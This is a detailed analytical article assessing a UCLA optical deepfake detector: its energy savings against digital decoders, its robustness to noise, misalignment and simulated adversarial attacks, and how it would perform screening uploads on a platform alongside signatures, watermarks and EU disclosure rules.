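The digital estimates could be too high or too low. The 5.5 picojoules per operation correspond to the graphics card's maximum power of 450 watts divided by its peak speed of about 83 trillion operations a second. Neural networks seldom reach that speed, so they usually use more energy per operation. Higher energy per operation would increase the millijoules that the optics save, but it would also increase the encoder's energy, so the saving still could not exceed 17.3% of the total.

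The team assumed 32-bit arithmetic, but developers often run finished networks with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which take less energy to process. If lower precision cut the energy per operation to a quarter, the deep digital decoder would use 9.3 mJ, only slightly more than the upper estimate of 8.2 mJ for optics at the bench's 60 patterns a second.

The calculation also doesn't separately list the energy used to decompress the video files or find the faces. Any detector that works on cropped faces has to do both, so the optics can't save any of this energy. If these steps took 50 mJ per video (an invented figure), the saving for the whole system would fall to about 13%.

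### Could a simpler digital decoder do the job?

Of the two digital decoders in the comparison, the decision trees use little energy but are barely useful, and the deep network uses more than 5,000 times as much energy. Kashani and colleagues write that they made the decoders as lightweight as possible while aiming for better performance, but they don't report trying a plain linear readout, a single weighted sum of the encoder's outputs.

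The obvious alternative that uses the least energy would need roughly 270,000 operations per video, which would take 0.0015 mJ at the team's rate of energy per operation. The optical decoder uses about 900 to 2,800 times as much. Moving the numbers in and out of memory would add to the chip's energy use, but in the optical version the chip also has to send the pattern to the display.

Linear readouts are common in optical computing. Laboratoire Kastler Brossel's *Using the colors of light to make optical computing more flexible* (2026) describes a system that sorts retina scans into eight disease categories. It sends each image through a glass diffuser, which scatters the light into a complicated pattern of bright and dark spots. A camera records the pattern, and a computer classifies it using linear regression. The researchers repeat this with several colours of laser light, each of which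 gives a different pattern, and take a majority vote. The result is less certain if the colours disagree.

In that system, the light extracts the features and the computer does the simple last step. The UCLA encoder has already extracted the features, so it is more plausible that a simple readout would be enough, provided the team retrained the encoder to work with it.

A digital decoder would have to be much simpler to match the optical decoder's energy use. The optical decoder uses 1.38–4.11 mJ, which is enough for 250 to 750 million operations on the graphics card, while the deep digital decoder needs about 6.8 billion. If a digital decoder with fewer than 250 million operations could reach about 98% accuracy, the optics would save no energy by the team's own method of counting. A linear readout would need nearly a thousand times fewer operations than that limit.

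### Comparing the optics with their own simulation

Kashani and colleagues also compared the optical decoder with its digital twin, which uses a chip to calculate the light's path. They found that the physical version used less energy and that its advantage grew as they added diffractive layers. Each layer adds another round of Fourier transforms to the simulation, while a finished physical layer needs no power.

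Using less energy than the digital twin is weaker evidence than beating a good digital classifier, because a chip doesn't have to simulate light to detect a deepfake. The twin calculates the light wave at about two million points, and the software then reduces the result to 30 brightness readings. No operator would run such a simulation to screen videos if a small network could give the same results.

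The comparison also leaves out the display's energy use. Kashani and colleagues explain that the digital encoder is the same in each case, but a simulation can read the encoder's pattern directly from memory, without a display. The laser and sensors use 0.7–3.3 mJ per pass, compared with 20.7–61.7 mJ for the complete optical decoder, including the display.

A rough estimate shows how much this matters. The standard count for a fast Fourier transform of $N$ points is $5N\log_2 N$ operations. Simulating one stretch of empty space takes two transforms and a multiplication at every point:

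$$2 \times 5N\log_2 N + 6N \approx 0.44\ \text{billion operations}$$

Here $N$ is 1,920 × 1,056, or about two million. At 5.5 picojoules per operation, the simulation would use 2.4 mJ for all 15 videos. Programmers often surround the pattern with zeros so that light leaving one edge of the simulated area doesn't reappear at the opposite edge. Doubling the width and height this way would raise the energy to about 10.5 mJ, still half the lower estimate for the optics.

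In the configuration the team built, the simulation might use less energy than the physical decoder once the display is counted. This isn't certain, because Fourier transforms move a lot of data and usually run well below a chip's peak efficiency. With two diffractive layers, the light crosses three stretches of space, and the same method gives an estimate of 7–32 mJ for the simulation, which overlaps with the range for the optics. The physical decoder therefore compares better with the simulation when it contains layers, as Kashani and colleagues argue, but the display narrows its advantage considerably.

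### "Around 10 times less energy"

The journal version apparently includes a more favourable comparison. According to Optics & Photonics News, the system with two diffractive layers outperformed the best digital deepfake detector while using about a tenth of the energy. The test apparently used DeepSpeak. The article doesn't name the digital detector or explain which parts of each system the energy figure covers.

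The tenfold figure could refer to the decoders alone. The preprint's upper estimate for the optical decoder is about 4.1 mJ, roughly a tenth of the 37.36 mJ used by the team's own deep digital decoder. If so, the saving for the whole system would again be a modest percentage, because both versions also use energy to run the shared encoder.

The figure could also refer to complete detectors. The UCLA system uses about 0.18 joules per video, so its rival would use about 1.8 joules. At the team's rate of energy per operation, that is about 330 billion operations, which fits the preprint's remark that leading detectors often need hundreds of billions. But most of the saving would then come from the UCLA system's small encoder. If the deep digital decoder replaced the light, the system would still use about an eighth of the rival's energy, although it might be less accurate than the version with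 layers.

Other researchers have tried to make digital detectors smaller. *Lightweight and hybrid transformer-based solution for quick and reliable deepfake detection* combines a vision transformer, which compares different parts of an image, and a linformer, a variant designed to make those comparisons with less computation. The goal was a detector that was accurate and quick to train. *ExpSpeech-Net* (Sharma and Dwivedi, 2026) analyzes facial expressions together with speech and is built around SqueezeNet, a compact image network. It selects only the most useful features before classifying a video.

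"Lightweight" can mean few weights, short training or few operations, and none of these directly measures the energy used per video. To find out whether the light-based detector uses less energy, the UCLA team could run it and several lightweight detectors on the same videos and measure the electricity each complete system uses, including the computer that feeds the display.

### The cost of turning data into light

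The display's large share of the energy reflects a general problem in optical computing. Light can perform enormous numbers of multiplications with almost no extra energy, but converting the data into light and the results back uses energy too.

Suppose a device has $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, and that every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. If it takes an energy of $e_{\text{in}}$ to convert each input into light and $e_{\text{out}}$ to read each output, the energy per multiplication is

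$$\frac{n\,e_{\text{in}} + m\,e_{\text{out}}}{nm} = \frac{e_{\text{in}}}{m} + \frac{e_{\text{out}}}{n}$$

The device becomes more efficient as it grows, because each conversion serves more multiplications. But it needs many useful outputs as well as many inputs, or the inputs will still use a lot of energy per multiplication.

The UCLA system needs only 15 verdicts, and a chip can reach them with far fewer operations than the four trillion multiplications in one pass through the decoder. If every point on the far side of the decoder counted as an output, each multiplication would take only 0.005–0.015 picojoules, and the light would seem about 370 to 1,100 times as efficient as the graphics card.

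Claims about optical computing depend heavily on the digital method researchers choose for comparison. In eeNews Europe's *optical neural networks into focus*, Demetri Psaltis, whose group in Switzerland built an optical image classifier, says it is up to a thousand times as power-efficient as the leading digital networks. The group writes an image's pixels onto a low-power laser beam several times as the beam reflects back on itself, which in effect multiplies the pixels by one another. This provides nonlinear steps that light doesn't undergo in empty space. Performing these steps with light could reduce conversions between optical and electronic signals, but a comparison with a large network doesn't show how the device would perform against the smallest network that can sort the same images.

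Wanjek (2026), in *These Japanese Researchers Hope AI Developers See the Light*, recounts that researchers seriously explored optical computing as an alternative to electronics from the 1960s to the 1980s, until advances in silicon outpaced it. Light is poorly suited to complicated logic and to storing data, but AI has revived interest because it consists largely of simple calculations repeated billions of times. Wanjek describes a system from the University of Tokyo and the Japanese company NTT that matched or outperformed more complicated neural networks with far fewer calculations. This was partly because the researchers simplified the network and the way it learns, so some of the saving might also be possible on an electronic chip.

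Light replaces more digital work in the UCLA laboratory's image generator than in its deepfake detector. Many digital image generators refine a picture over hundreds or thousands of steps, while the optical version needs one round of digital encoding and one pass of light, according to UCLA Samueli. In the deepfake detector, light replaces a stage that accounts for only 17% of the digital version's energy. To save much more, the optics would have to take over some of the encoder's convolutional layers. Those layers have nonlinear steps between them, so a system that returned to the chip for each step would use energy on another conversion every time.

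## Can poor video, misaligned parts or deliberate attack defeat it?

In tests by Kashani and colleagues, strong noise in the picture made the detector miss more than half of the fakes, a serious failure for a first filter. The detector performed much better under JPEG compression and small shifts in its optical parts. How well it resists deliberate attack is less clear, because the team tested only simulated attackers who had no access to the system.

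### Noise, blur and compression

The team tested the version of the detector that handles 15 videos per pass on frames degraded in three ways that did not occur in the training data. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel, Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, and JPEG compression discards fine detail to make the file smaller.

| Degradation | Measure | Milder levels | Strongest levels |
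|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Sensitivity | above about 95% | below about 50% |
| Blur | Accuracy | above about 94% (mild), above about 78% (moderate) | about 60% |
| JPEG compression | Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity | above about 93% | noticeably lower |

Sensitivity held for noise levels up to 0.05, where the level is the standard deviation of the random changes in pixel brightness. If black is 0 and white is 1, as is usual, noise at 0.05 typically shifts a pixel by about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. With JPEG compression, sensitivity dropped at quality settings below 30, where the damage is plain to see. JPEG software divides a picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of striped patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. On the usual quality scale, the rounding is about eight times as coarse at 30 as at 90.

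Blur removes fine patterns. A Gaussian blur with a width of $s$ pixels multiplies the strength of stripes that repeat every $p$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2 s^2/p^2}$$

If the faint grid left by enlarging a generated face repeats every four pixels, a one-pixel blur cuts the grid to 29% of its strength, and a two-pixel blur cuts it to less than 1%.

Noise leaves the grid in place but covers it. In the Fourier transform of a picture with $n$ pixels, a regular pattern of strength $a$ stands out from noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ by a factor of about

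$$\frac{a\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}$$

For a face of 50,000 pixels, a grid of strength 0.01 and noise of 0.05, the factor is about 22, even though the noise at any one pixel is five times as strong as the grid. Real traces are less regular, but the calculation suggests that the failure may come partly from the encoder's training and not only from lost information. Training on noisy frames, a common precaution, might recover some sensitivity. An operator could also measure each video's graininess and send the grainiest straight to the second-stage model.

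Kashani and colleagues argue that most real-world flaws fall in the mild and moderate ranges, and conclude that the system "can operate reliably under practical deployment conditions". That conclusion is too generous for blur because, at 78% accuracy, 22% of verdicts are wrong, ten times the usual rate.

The team also doesn't report any tests with video compression. Formats such as H.264 store most frames as changes from other frames, so the damage differs from JPEG's and varies over time. Downloading a clip and uploading it again may also shrink it and compress it a second time, but the team describes each type of damage separately. The detector has been exposed to some video compression, since Celeb-DF's real clips came from YouTube, but the tests don't show how further compression would affect it.

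These tests mainly measure the encoder, because the light receives only the encoder's pattern. The team doesn't report how the fully digital version did on the same degraded frames, so the results don't show that light works better than a chip on poor video. The team also doesn't say whether these tests used the laser or the simulation, though the two agreed closely on undamaged video.

### When the parts shift

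The detector's parts can become misaligned if heat expands their mounts or an engineer installs one slightly out of place. Kashani and colleagues studied random shifts of the display and the sensors. The standard version performed worse once the sideways shift exceeded about 96 micrometres. A version trained with random shifts stayed close to its best performance up to 200 micrometres, about a fifteenth of the width of a video channel.

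The laboratory calls this kind of training vaccination. Ordinary training looks for the weights $w$ that give the smallest error with every part in its intended place. Vaccination keeps drawing new random shifts $\Delta$ and looks for the weights with the smallest average error over all of them:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\big[\,\text{error}(w,\Delta)\,\big]$$

The encoder learns to write patterns that still send most of the light to the correct sensor area after a small displacement.

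Shifts of up to 2 millimetres along the beam changed the results by less than about 0.05%, with or without vaccination. The display turns the light by less than 2 degrees, so an extra 2 millimetres of travel moves the light sideways by at most 65 micrometres, which even the standard version tolerates.

Both sideways limits are whole numbers of display pixels, 12 and 25, which suggests that the team simulated the shifts instead of moving real parts. The tolerances look sufficient for ordinary warming, since an aluminium post 10 centimetres tall grows by about 46 micrometres when warmed by 20 degrees Celsius. Rotation could cause more trouble, and the reported shifts don't include it. Turning the display by one degree would move its left and right edges by about 134 micrometres. Diffractive layers would also have to line up with the display, because each part of their relief is designed for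 a particular part of the beam.

### Ten simulated attackers

An adversarial perturbation is a faint change to a video, computed to make a detector err. It can be much fainter than the random noise needed to cause the same error, because an attacker looks for the change that most affects the verdict.

Kashani and colleagues simulated ten attackers, each with some of the Celeb-DF training videos but no access to the encoder or the optics. Each attacker designed a single faint pattern to fool another detector, based on Xception, and the team added it to every frame of the test videos. This is a transfer attack, which works only if the two detectors have similar weaknesses. The team tested the patterns at four strengths, changing each pixel by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Even the strongest was fainter than the random noise that the UCLA detector had tolerated.

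Accuracy fell as the attacks grew stronger. The version with diffractive layers held up better than the fully digital version: its specificity was 10–25% higher and the attack success rate was 5–12% lower. These figures come from simulations, as do the preprint's other results with diffractive layers.

The layers apparently did little to stop fakes from getting through. The team equates a lower attack success rate with higher accuracy, which on a balanced test is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The change in sensitivity is therefore

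$$\Delta_{\text{sensitivity}} = 2\,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} - \Delta_{\text{specificity}}$$

The lower ends of the two ranges give 2 × 5 − 10 = 0 points, and the upper ends give 2 × 12 − 25 = −1 point. If the paired figures come from the same attacks, nearly all the improvement comes from the layered version correctly passing real videos. This would help against someone who alters genuine footage to get it flagged, but not against someone trying to get a fake past the filter.

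As on DeepSpeak, much of the accuracy gain might have come from a better threshold. Kashani and colleagues instead attribute the resilience to the system's parameters being physically hidden. Their test can't support that explanation, because the attackers had no access to the fully digital version's parameters either.

Attackers who know more about a system are harder to defend against. In *ROPUST*, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) note that many defences have drawn criticism for creating a false sense of security, because their developers didn't test them against attacks adapted to those defences. The UCLA test didn't include adapted attacks either.

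Experiments with other analog hardware show how much an attacker's access can matter. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) describes earlier work in which running neural networks on analog memory arrays gave substantial protection against attackers who were unaware of the hardware, but much less against those with complete access. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024), Lammie, Büchel and colleagues tested a real chip of this kind, which stores a network's weights as electrical conductances. They had it sort small photographs and counted an attack as successful only if the chip had classified the original picture correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes wouldn't count.

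The chip was harder to fool than the digital versions of the same network, and some protection remained even against attackers with full access. Lammie and colleagues traced the protection to random noise in the hardware, which makes it hard to calculate a change that works reliably. The noise also reduced the chip's accuracy on unaltered pictures to 84.31%, about four points below that of the exact digital network. The UCLA optics may provide less of this protection. Their accuracy on Celeb-DF was within 0.33 points of the simulation's, so random disturbances in the light seem to change few verdicts.

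In *Physics-aware Complex-valued Adversarial Machine Learning in Reconfigurable Diffractive All-optical Neural Network*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) built a diffractive network, compared it with conventional digital ones, and found that its behavior under attack was statistically different. But their network is all-optical, while the UCLA system uses a digital encoder to process the video before it reaches the optics. If an altered video makes the encoder produce the pattern of a real one, the fixed optics can't correct the error.

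### Can the hardware keep a secret?

Kashani and colleagues also argue that the optical decoder is harder to manipulate than a digital network, whose output can be altered by anyone who obtains its weights. The decoder's parameters are hard to measure precisely, even for someone who has the device. The researchers consider such measurement nearly impossible when the decoder contains diffractive layers, because an attacker would have to map the layers' surface relief at the diffraction limit, the finest detail that light can resolve. Optics & Photonics News goes further, describing the system as inherently resilient to attack because it is physical.

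This protects only the optics. Someone could still steal or leak the file containing the encoder's weights. Without layers, there is little to keep secret in the optics, because light crosses empty space according to a textbook formula and an attacker would need to find only a few quantities, such as the distances and the sensor positions. Their exact values matter less because the detector tolerates misalignment. If moving a part by 2 millimetres along the beam hardly affects the verdicts, an attacker doesn't need to know its position more precisely than that.

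The layers hide more from an attacker, since each could have millions of points. But the team designs them in a simulation, so a file describing the exact relief exists before anyone makes a layer. An attacker who had that file wouldn't have to measure the layers.

An attacker may not need to know a detector's internal details. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) showed that it is practical to copy a remotely deployed model by training another on its answers. They distinguish a copy that performs the task well from one that matches the original on every input, and argue that learning from answers can't produce the second kind. A less exact copy could still help someone prepare a transfer attack. The copying method needs only the answers, so it doesn't matter whether a chip or a beam of light produced them. Kashani and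 colleagues are therefore right that hardware reduces the risk of copying only where the attacker has to reproduce its internal parts.

Security engineers generally avoid depending on a secret design, because a leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked key. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (2025) presents VeriLight, a light-based system that comes closer to this principle. At a live speech, VeriLight varies the lighting too subtly for people to notice, which leaves a signature in every genuine recording. A cryptographic code secures the signature, and the developers tested the system against attackers who knew how it worked. But VeriLight can protect only events where someone has installed it, while the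 UCLA detector can check any video that shows a face.

### What measurement costs an attacker

Someone who stole the encoder but not the design of the layers would still need access to the device, laboratory equipment and the skill to use it. Few people who post deepfakes are likely to have all three, so this barrier can be worth having even if a determined attacker could get past it.

Cappelli and colleagues tested a similar barrier with an optical processor from the French company LightOn. It sends light through a material that scatters it at random, and the result is

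$$y = |Ux|^2$$

Here $x$ is the input, $U$ is a huge table of random weights fixed by the material, and $y$ is the brightness at the sensors. No one designed $U$, so there is no design file to steal. An attacker who had the processor could feed it inputs and record the brightness, but the sensors don't record phase, so working out $U$ would require a demanding calculation called phase retrieval.

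An idealised attacker who already knew part of $U$ seemed able to overcome the defence, even when that knowledge was crude. Real phase-retrieval methods only partly reduced the protection, because they find a table that predicts the brightness well without matching $U$ itself. Cappelli and colleagues added the processor to networks that were already resistant to attack, so not all of the protection came from the processor. They acknowledge that hidden optical parameters alone protect less well than training a network on adversarial examples.

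The UCLA layers would have far fewer secret values than the matrix $U$ in the LightOn defence. According to *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (2021), which describes an earlier version of that defence, $U$ can have a million rows and a million columns and take up about 8 terabytes. Two diffractive layers with as many points as the UCLA display would have about four million values in total, although measuring them could still be difficult.

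The operator of the LightOn defence can also switch to a new random table regularly and retrain only the final classifier, so an attacker might not have time to recover one table before the next replaces it. An operator of the UCLA system would have to manufacture new layers to do the same. Regularly retraining the encoder would be cheaper and would make stolen weights out of date, though the new encoder could share some of the old one's weaknesses.

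## Could it screen videos on a real platform?

If 1% of a platform's videos were face swaps like those in Celeb-DF, the UCLA system would catch nearly all of them and clear about 95% of uploads. But about four in five flagged videos would be genuine. The system would also miss many fakes that rely on sound, show no face or alter only a few seconds of a clip. Kashani and colleagues tested it only on research collections and clips they generated, so its accuracy on ordinary uploads is unknown.

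### A million uploads

The table applies the measured error rates to a million uploads and assumes that flagged videos go to a stronger model, as the team proposes. The figures are calculated and do not come from a trial.

| Share of fakes | Error rates from | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Real videos flagged | Flags that are right | Videos sent on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Celeb-DF | 9,986 | 14 | 42,372 | 19% | 5.2% |
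| 0.1% | Celeb-DF | 999 | 1 | 42,757 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 1% | Veo 3 | 9,761 | 239 | 79,200 | 11% | 8.9% |
| 0.1% | Veo 3 | 976 | 24 | 79,920 | 1.2% | 8.1% |
| 50% | Celeb-DF | 499,300 | 700 | 21,400 | 96% | 52% |

If $p$ is the share of uploads that are fake, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{p \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{p \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

At the Celeb-DF rates, the system flags 99.86% of fakes and 4.28% of real videos, so a fake is about 23 times as likely to be flagged as a real video. A flag is strong evidence of a fake, but if a platform had 99 real videos for every fake, false alarms would still outnumber fakes by about four to one.

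The false alarm rate is also the least certain part of the calculation. The test included only 105 real videos, so the true specificity on similar footage could plausibly be anywhere from 90.0% to 98.2%. If 1% of uploads were fake, between 9% and 36% of flagged videos would be fake, and the stronger model would receive between 3% and 11% of all uploads.

### Is the extra work "minimal"?

Kashani and colleagues expect the false alarms to place a minimal burden on the stronger model. If the first stage needs $c_1$ operations per video, the stronger model needs $c_2$, and a share $r$ of videos goes on to it, the average work per upload is

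$$c_1 + r\,c_2$$

The encoder needs about 32 billion operations per video. If the stronger model needs 200 billion and receives 5.2% of uploads, the average is about 43 billion per video, roughly a fifth of what running the stronger model on every upload would take. False alarms account for about 8.5 billion of that average. They add about a quarter to the encoder's computation, so calling the addition "minimal" is a slight exaggeration, but the filter still saves a lot of computation. It would save nothing if the stronger model needed fewer than about 34 billion operations per video.

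The claim is much less convincing if people have to review the flagged videos. At one minute each, all 52,358 would take about 870 hours.

A good second model would leave far fewer videos for people to review. Suppose it catches 99% of the fakes it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the real videos (invented rates). It would then flag 9,886 fakes and about 420 real videos, so 96% of its flags would be right. But it would receive only the real videos that the first detector wrongly flagged, and the same blurry picture or odd lighting might cause errors in both. If the second model wrongly flagged 10% of these videos, that would be about 4,200 real videos, and only 70% of its flags would be right. The team could measure this by running a second model on the real videos that its own system wrongly flags, but the preprint doesn't include such a test.

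False alarms might also affect the same people repeatedly. An average false alarm rate of 4% could mean that every creator occasionally has a video flagged, or that a few creators have nearly all of theirs flagged because of their camera, lighting or make-up.

### How many uploads are fake?

The share of uploads that are fake affects these results more than any other figure, and there is no good measurement of it. In the CBS News report, Hany Farid estimated that half of widely viewed content is fake. If half of all uploads were fake too, 96% of the system's flags would be right, but the filter would send more than half of all videos to the stronger model and save only about a third of the computation. The share among uploads could be much lower than Farid's estimate, because a few popular fakes can make up a large share of views but a tiny share of uploads.

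Veltman (2026), in *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?*, describes social media as rife with AI-generated celebrities but gives no figure for how common fakes are. The article also reports that fake clips of late-night television hosts are easier to make than other deepfakes.

A platform couldn't work out the share reliably from the system's own flags. In principle, if a share $f$ of uploads is flagged, the share of fakes is

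$$p = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If 5.24% of uploads are flagged and the specificity is 95.72%, the formula gives a 1% share of fakes. But if the specificity on that platform were 94.8%, false alarms alone could explain almost all the flags. If it were 98%, the share of fakes would be about 3.3%. The platform would get a better estimate by having experts investigate a random sample of uploads.

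A platform also doesn't need to act on every fake. The detector can't distinguish a fraudulent advertisement from an obvious joke made with the same face-swapping software, so someone still has to decide which AI-made videos break the platform's rules.

### Speed matters more than volume

A fake can do most of its damage before anyone has examined it. In a profile that the UCLA Faculty Association (2026) reposted on its blog, Farid says that after about 20 minutes, "the whole ballgame's basically over". According to the profile, the half-life of an average social media post is less than 90 seconds. Farid remained confident that he could resolve almost any case, but he often finished after people had accepted the fake as fact.

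A fast first stage could help a platform screen videos. On a busy platform, the 15 videos needed to fill the display would arrive almost immediately, so waiting for them would cause little delay. A chip that encodes 309 videos a second could encode a million in about 54 minutes.

Most of the delay would come from the follow-up checks. The face-movement method ExposeAnyone, for example, takes 25 seconds to check eight seconds of video. Even if all 52,358 flagged videos were that short, one graphics chip would need about 15 days to check them, and a platform would need more than 360 chips to finish in an hour. The method also works only for people whose genuine videos are available, so it could check only some of the flagged videos.

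The platform has to decide what to do with flagged videos until the stronger model has checked them. Holding them back would delay more than 42,000 genuine uploads per million, including urgent news footage, but publishing them would let the fakes spread. The platform could limit both harms by publishing flagged videos but not recommending them to other users until the check is done.

### What the filter would miss

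The system analyses only images, so it could not detect a cloned voice over genuine footage. *The Concept of Post Fact Society*, an online forum thread, reproduces a press report about a TikTok video that showed the White House with what sounded like Donald Trump berating his cabinet. The video had no AI label, and more than three million people viewed it within days, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation. The deception was in the sound, and if the picture showed only the building, the UCLA system would also have had no face to analyse.

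Generated footage of explosions, floods or military equipment may not show a face. The software would have to send videos without a face to another detector, because passing them automatically would let all such fakes through. In crowd scenes, the system would have to either choose one face, and perhaps miss the forged one, or check several, which would multiply the encoder's work.

Some misleading videos contain no generated material. *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures*, the paper on the VeriLight system, mentions widely shared clips that supposedly showed Nancy Pelosi and Kamala Harris giving speeches while drunk. Changing the playback speed can create this impression. The UCLA detector would probably pass a slowed clip as real, because its encoder processes each frame separately and slowing a clip barely changes the individual frames.

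Short forgeries can escape simply because the system samples so few frames. If 5% of a clip is fake, such as three seconds in a minute, the probability that 12 random frames all miss the forged part is

$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

The 18-video version, which uses 16 frames, would still miss the forged frames 44% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the system would need 59 random frames, which would take almost five times as much computation as 12. Spacing the 12 frames evenly from a random starting point would take no more computation than choosing them all at random. If the forged frames were in a single stretch, this would lower the chance of missing them from 54% to 40%.

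### From an optical bench to a data centre

The team tested the detector as a row of separate parts on a laboratory bench. The two lenses that reproduce the light wave in front of the camera take up about 40 centimetres of the beam's path, nearly the width of a standard server rack. Engineers could fold the path with mirrors, use shorter lenses or perhaps leave out the original two, since they only move the wave closer to the camera. They would also have to fix the parts in a case that keeps out dust and limits vibration.

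An operator would also need to test every channel regularly with videos known to be real or fake, because a display or laser can deteriorate gradually and a fault might affect only some of the 15 channels. These tests would also reveal errors after a software update.

The detector would need repeated retraining as new video generators appear. The team adapted it to Veo 3 with only 50 generated videos, but an operator would first have to notice a new generator and collect labelled examples, which could take much longer than the training. After each update, the operator would also have to check that the detector still catches older fakes and retest how often it flags real videos as fake.

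A trial on a platform would have to be much larger than the published tests. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 6,300 different real videos. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 0.5% of fakes, testers would need to run it on about 600 different fakes without a miss. If 1% of uploads were fake, testers would have to examine about 60,000 random uploads to find that many. They would also need to establish which videos were fake without relying on the detector, for example by tracing the original recordings.

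Missed fakes would be hard to find after deployment. If 1% of videos were fake and the detector had the same error rates as on Celeb-DF, about one in 68,000 of the videos it passed would be fake, so an audit of 10,000 passed videos would probably find none. At the Veo 3 error rates, about one in 3,800 would be fake, and the same audit would probably find two or three.

Independent assessments of the system are scarce. Optics & Photonics News quotes only the UCLA team. Курбанова (2026), in *Проверка на свет*, a report in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, writes that the approach could make video analysis cheaper but that its use will require further trials. Farid, speaking about detection in general, said in Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that deepfakes have become good enough to evade tools he created himself. That is a reason to doubt that any detector's score on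 a 2019 dataset, including this one's, will last.

### Marking videos at the source

Other methods try to trace where a video came from, so they don't depend on fakes containing visible flaws. With signed provenance records, a camera or app calculates a short code from the video file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether the file has changed. Editing software can add its own signed record of each change.

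The VeriLight paper notes that the signature depends on exact pixel values, so even harmless compression breaks it unless the platform or editing program signs the new file. Recording a signed video also requires suitable hardware or a special app. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that a video is fake, at least while most genuine videos don't have one.

Watermarks take the opposite approach, marking the fakes. A generator hides a signal in its videos that software can later look for. This works well for users who don't mind disclosure, but someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator without a watermark. Columbia Technology Ventures' *Light-based signature platform for deepfake prevention* warns that generative AI can also remove watermarks and digital signatures.

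Visible labels often depend on creators' honesty too. According to the press report in *The Concept of Post Fact Society*, platforms have relied largely on creators to disclose AI-generated content, and creators don't always do so.

VeriLight gives the speaker control through a device at the event, which films the speaker and summarises the face's identity and movements in a code of only 150 bits. Similar faces and movements produce similar codes, so ordinary compression doesn't invalidate them. The device then projects the secured code as faint changes in the light on a nearby surface, such as a wall or podium.

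Software checks a video by reading the codes from the light and comparing them with the face shown in the same few seconds. If someone has changed the face or lips, they no longer match the codes. The researchers tested this on 257 minutes of recordings and more than 1,300 pairs of real and deepfaked videos, and the system caught all the falsified ones. Its AUROC was at least 0.99, and at least 0.90 when as little as 1.35 seconds of a video had changed. The UCLA system checks 12 random frames, so it could easily miss an edit that short.

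VeriLight and the UCLA detector both use a spatial light modulator, but they use it for very different purposes. VeriLight's modulator adds evidence to a scene before anyone makes a fake. The tests covered cameras up to 3 metres away and viewing angles up to 60 degrees, and the developers assume the cameras stay still. VeriLight could suit a press conference with a few fixed cameras, but it can't replace a general filter for uploads.

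### Disclosure rules in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now makes some of this marking and labelling compulsory. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, although an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027. The only exception was for marking by generators already on the market, which, according to the European Commission (2026), must comply from 2 December 2026.

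Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't seem to oblige a platform to run a detector merely because it hosts other people's videos. The duty to disclose deepfakes falls on "deployers", broadly those who use an AI system, and the law doesn't single out platforms. That duty had no grace period, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) describe a voluntary code of practice that sets out practical steps for marking and labelling.

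These rules should make honest uses of AI easier to recognise, but people who intend to deceive have little reason to follow them. Detectors could help find unlabelled fakes. But if only one in five of the UCLA system's flags is right, a flag would be weak evidence that someone had broken the law.

### Combining a filter with signatures and watermarks

A platform could check for signatures and watermarks before running the UCLA system, but the two checks would affect the system's flags differently. If 1% of a million uploads were fake and valid signatures let the platform skip 300,000 genuine videos, false alarms would fall from about 42,400 to 29,500, and the share of flagged videos that are fake would rise from 19% to 25%.

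Suppose instead that watermarks identify 8,000 of the 10,000 fakes. The platform would catch those easily, but the filter would still wrongly flag about 42,400 real videos while looking for the remaining 2,000 fakes. Only 4.5% of the videos it flagged would be fake. As watermarking improves, fakes will become rarer among the videos left for the filter, and its specificity will matter more.
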